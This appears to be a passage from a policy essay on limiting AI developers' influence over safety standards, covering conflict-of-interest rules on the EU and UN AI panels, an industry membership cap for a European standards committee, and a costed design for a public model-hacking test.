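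Some of the sharpest disagreement in the United States is about who should decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Amodei would let the government block a risky model in advance. Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers, as he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and to hold them liable afterwards if they get it wrong. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. A developer can help measure whether a model has reached such a threshold, but if it also chooses the threshold, it is deciding how much risk the public will take so that it can sell a product.

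### Findings that would change minds

The case for putting developers on the committee is weaker if outsiders can write equally good tests. A standards body could check this by giving the same drafting task to two groups, one with company engineers and one without, and letting both run the models and question the companies' staff. Researchers would hold back 20 real incidents that neither group knew about and count how many each group's test would have caught. If the group with engineers caught 16 and the other caught 15, it would be hard to justify including the companies on grounds of expertise. If the group without engineers caught only 8, excluding the companies would look reckless.

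The case for excluding developers also depends on what they ask for. If committees opened their records and developers' comments had made tests stricter about as often as weaker, including when this cost the developer money, the comparison with tobacco would be much weaker. It would be stronger if internal documents, like the letter about Marlboro's tar reading, showed a developer's staff describing how they chose a test because their dangerous model would pass it.

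Sacks's charge can be tested too. If Congress passed rules like Amodei's, researchers could compare what small and large developers spent on compliance, and check whether fewer new companies entered the market just above the threshold than just below it. Even a clear difference wouldn't settle whether the rules were a mistake, because some of the companies kept out might have built dangerous models.

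## What could carry over to AI safety standards

Public laboratories could write their own cigarette test partly because anyone can buy cigarettes. Rules that limited industry's influence in other fields often relied on similarly ordinary conditions. Some of these conditions also hold for AI safety standards, but others don't because a few companies control the most capable models, keep many test results secret and replace their models every few months.

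### Whether the original conditions hold at each stage

Codex's separate pesticide panels and WHO's tobacco laboratories both depend on evidence that stays useful for a long time and that outsiders can get. A rat study of a pesticide stays useful for decades, and a company that wants a residue limit for the pesticide has a reason to hand the study over.

Evidence about frontier models is harder to get, because outsiders without the developer's help have to rely largely on what it publishes. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the UN's panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on such evidence. The blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, by flyingpenguin, gives an example. The panel cites two Anthropic pages and a post by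 a participant in an Anthropic programme for its claims about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Those sources may be accurate, but they are a poor basis for a test that Anthropic would have to pass.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its newest models, and the company disabled the models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, the news outlet Rudaw reported. An international committee testing those models would have lost access for 18 days, and a future order could end its access permanently.

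IARC can keep scientists with conflicts of interest out of drafting because enough qualified people have no ties to the manufacturers. The same is probably true of AI, at least for some subjects. The EU filled all 60 seats on a scientific panel that excludes developers' staff. The UN received more than 2,600 applications for 40 places on its panel, although that doesn't show how many applicants could design a difficult test. Independent drafters are easier to find for a hacking test, which mostly requires knowledge of network security, than for a standard on supervising frontier model training, which few people outside the companies have done.

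National votes are a useful check on the drafters if the voters have different interests and are well informed. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their national bodies have good reason to think about the potential victims of an attack. But many lack the knowledge to spot a bad clause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at evaluating and verifying AI systems than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

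Conflict-of-interest rules for individuals also do not address governments that want a test their own companies will pass. States already distrust each other's experts. When the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported.

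At the approval stage, the European Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 worked because the law was detailed and companies wanted the presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested a harmonised standard for frontier models, companies would again want the Commission to cite it. But officials would have less to check the standard against, because the AI Act doesn't specify how good at hacking a model may be. The United States has no equivalent approval step, and California's SB 53 lets developers choose which standards they follow.

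The older fields offer the least help with revising standards. The EU can still use a cigarette test from the early 1990s because cigarettes burn much as they did then, and Codex could take 13 years to revise its standard for follow-up formula. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's small test network lasted until April 2026 and its hardened one only until December. Bisconti and Galisai argue that one evaluation at launch isn't enough for a model that keeps changing, but that repeating the full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to define which changes require a new assessment.

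A standards body could vote on the general method and let a public laboratory update the test networks without another vote. That would give the laboratory a lot of power over which models pass, so its staff would need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as those for the standard's drafters.

### A one-third cap on JTC 21

Suppose JTC 21 adopted ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards. On Corporate Europe Observatory's 2025 count, companies and consultancies had 78 experts and everyone else had 65. If nobody joined, the number of business experts, *b*, could be no more than a third of the new total:

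*b* ≤ (*b* + 65) / 3, so 2*b* ≤ 65 and *b* = 32.

The other 46 business members would have to leave. To keep all 78, the committee would need at least 234 members (3 × 78), 156 of them from outside business. It would have to add 91 people from outside business, seven times the number of civil-society experts on the list.

The result depends heavily on how the committee defines its categories. If it put consultancies in a category of their own, companies could keep 44 of their 54 seats and all 24 consultants could stay. The committee would then comply with the cap, but 68 of its 133 members (51 per cent) would still come from business.

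Even a strict cap on industry experts in JTC 21 would change little, because national standards bodies, not those experts, cast the formal vote. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members of the national AI committee came from industry, and the cap would not remove any of them.

The cap would therefore have to apply to the national committees. The Dutch committee could keep 11 of its 30 industry members if nobody else joined, or all 30 if it recruited 38 more people from outside industry. Someone would also have to count employees of the same company across countries, since a firm with one person in each of seven committees could comply with the cap everywhere and still influence seven votes. Consultants would have to name their clients, since some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where those companies have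 no office.

A cap on industry's share of the drafting group would be simpler. If five people write the text, a one-third limit allows one from industry, and the committee has to find four qualified outsiders instead of 91.

### Conflict-of-interest rules on the EU and UN panels

The EU and the UN have each set up a scientific panel on AI. Neither panel writes standards, but their rules are the closest equivalent in AI to IARC's.

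The EU panel advises the Commission's AI Office, including on how to test general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) asked them to submit these declarations when they applied. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

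The panel can also get information that IARC's working groups cannot. A member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand data from a developer if a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) agrees. The AI Office can refuse the request, and only the members working on that task see the data.

Industry has seats on a separate body, the 174-member Advisory Forum, alongside civil society and academia. The Commission appointed it at the same time as the scientific panel, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can also hold hearings with companies, but the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. This arrangement is close to what the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), it urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest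 on the panel rather than try to manage them, and to consider conflicted experts for the forum instead.

The regulation doesn't specifically ban members from owning shares in a developer, holding a university post that a developer helps to fund, or joining the panel just after leaving a developer's staff. Members may have to declare such interests, but the AI Office has to decide whether they matter. The regulation also doesn't stop members from collaborating with companies. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the 24-country study, whose contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Banning this sort of work would isolate the panel from much of the field.

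The panel has been working since June 2026. The European Commission has published the members' names and declarations. Most members work in academia. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models.

The UN relies on disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. No more than two members may have the same affiliation. But company employees can join, and the resolution contains no recusal rule. The disclosure rule became stricter during the negotiations, since a June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts (United Nations, 2025).

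Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments broadly agreed the panel needed protection from big technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. They may know things the other members don't, and they can't outvote the rest, but without a recusal rule they could help draft passages about their own employers' models.

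The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that, to encourage political buy-in, an Advisory Council should approve the panel's final report and be able to change its wording by a two-thirds majority. Such a council could remove a passage that favoured a panel member's employer, but it could also soften an unwelcome finding. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

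When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, it named its funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report didn't state the amounts or include members' declarations. They called for a standing conflict-of-interest committee, recusal rules and pooled funding that no donor could earmark for a particular report. They stressed that the missing information wasn't evidence of capture. Ahmed reports that in September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026).

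Both panels are too new to show whether the EU's stricter rules lead to different advice. Researchers could compare the panels' conclusions about the same models, but the comparison would be rough because the panels have different tasks and share at least one member, Yoshua Bengio.

### The developers' own standards body

None of these rules would apply to standards that developers write among themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in a July 2026 essay (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). His model was FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

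Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The lack of federal oversight is an important difference from FINRA, which works under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

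The planned authority would also write the criteria for which models need testing. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. The working group had discussed the head of METR as a possible scientific adviser, though it hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. An independent adviser might improve the tests, but this appointment would give METR another tie to companies it investigates.

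There is a good case for letting AI companies write their own safety tests, because they can agree on a test in months, and a voluntary test may be better than none. ISO or CEN rules on balanced membership don't apply to a private group, but governments can decide how much legal weight its standards have. A law could require the group to publish who wrote a standard, and an independent laboratory to repeat the test, before giving it that weight. Without some such condition, a company kept out of drafting one standard could help write another and follow that instead.

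### A committee for one hacking test

Suppose the European Commission asks for a standard that measures whether a model can break into a defended company network without human help. Developers would gain from a test network with unrealistically strong defences, because a model that can't break in looks harmless. Companies that sell security products might prefer a weak network, which would make AI look more dangerous and their products more necessary. The committee writing the standard therefore needs rules that limit the influence of both groups.

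**Data.** A public laboratory builds the networks and runs the tests. Each developer has to supply a version of its model that has the cyber safeguards turned off, answer the same written questions and send an engineer to a recorded hearing. Hospitals, banks and power companies describe their defences, so the drafters don't have to guess what a typical network looks like.

**Drafting.** Eight people write the text: three security specialists from public agencies, two academics, two network defenders from organizations likely to be attacked, and a statistician. Anyone who has worked for, had a contract with or owned shares in an AI developer or security vendor in the past two years is ineligible. The developers' engineers can comment in writing but can't draft.

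**Declarations.** The drafters, the laboratory's staff and members of the national committees declare their jobs, clients, shares, grants and job offers, as well as any free access to models and its value. The secretariat publishes these declarations and circulates them before each meeting.

National standards bodies vote as usual, but each national committee has to meet the one-third cap. A company may take part in only one national committee for this standard.

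**Approval.** The Commission decides whether to cite the standard, with advice from members of the EU scientific panel who didn't help write it. The committee specifies how to measure a model's success rate. The Commission proposes the maximum allowed rate, and member states vote on it.

**Confidentiality.** The laboratory publishes the method, the number of runs and each model's success rate. Drafters can read records of the runs in a secure room. Only the laboratory and a few Commission officials have access to the network layouts and any working attacks, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. Publishing only averages would do little to protect developers because there are so few of them. Given an average for two companies, each could use its own result to work out the other's.

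The table gives the likeliest way round each rule.

| Rule | Likeliest way round it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers provide the model | They send a weaker version than the one they use or sell | Compare the two on harmless tasks, and fine companies for false statements |
| Foreign testers get access | The US government blocks it | Test jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
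| No developer or vendor staff among the drafters | A drafter expects a job with one later | A two-year wait before taking one |
| Everyone declares clients | A consultant names a law firm that is acting for a developer | Require the name of whoever ultimately pays |
| One-third cap in national committees | Trade associations and business customers argue the developer's case | Count them as industry |
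| Commission approves the standard | Companies lobby for a lenient limit | Publish the meetings and the reasons for the limit |
| Results stay confidential only for security | A developer calls an embarrassing result dangerous | The laboratory decides, and gives its reasons in writing |
| The laboratory updates the networks | Developers press for defences that few real companies have | Base each update on a new survey of actual networks |

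The work could take a year: one month for declarations and the hearing, five to build the networks and write the draft, two for a second laboratory to repeat the tests, three for the national enquiry and one for approval. EN 18286 took 21 months, but it covered a provider's whole quality management system.

Eight drafters working half-time for a year (four person-years), eight full-time laboratory engineers and two full-time secretariat staff add up to 14 person-years, or €1.68 million if each person-year costs €120,000. Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a success. At an assumed €200 a run, that is €60,000 per model, or €300,000 for five. If each run lasts ten hours and the laboratory has 20 copies of the network, it can test a model in about six days.

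The first year would therefore cost about €2 million, a little less than half of what the EU spends each year on all the standards work of its four stakeholder organisations. Keeping the test up to date would cost about €1.2 million a year, with seven staff and six new models to test. The Commission could charge developers a levy and pay the laboratory from a common fund, so that no company pays its own tester.

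If five developers split the first year's cost, each would pay about €400,000, so cost is a weak argument against the plan. Finding the eight laboratory engineers may be harder than raising the money. Developers want people with the same skills and can outbid a public laboratory, and every engineer who learns to run the test becomes more useful to the companies that have to pass it.
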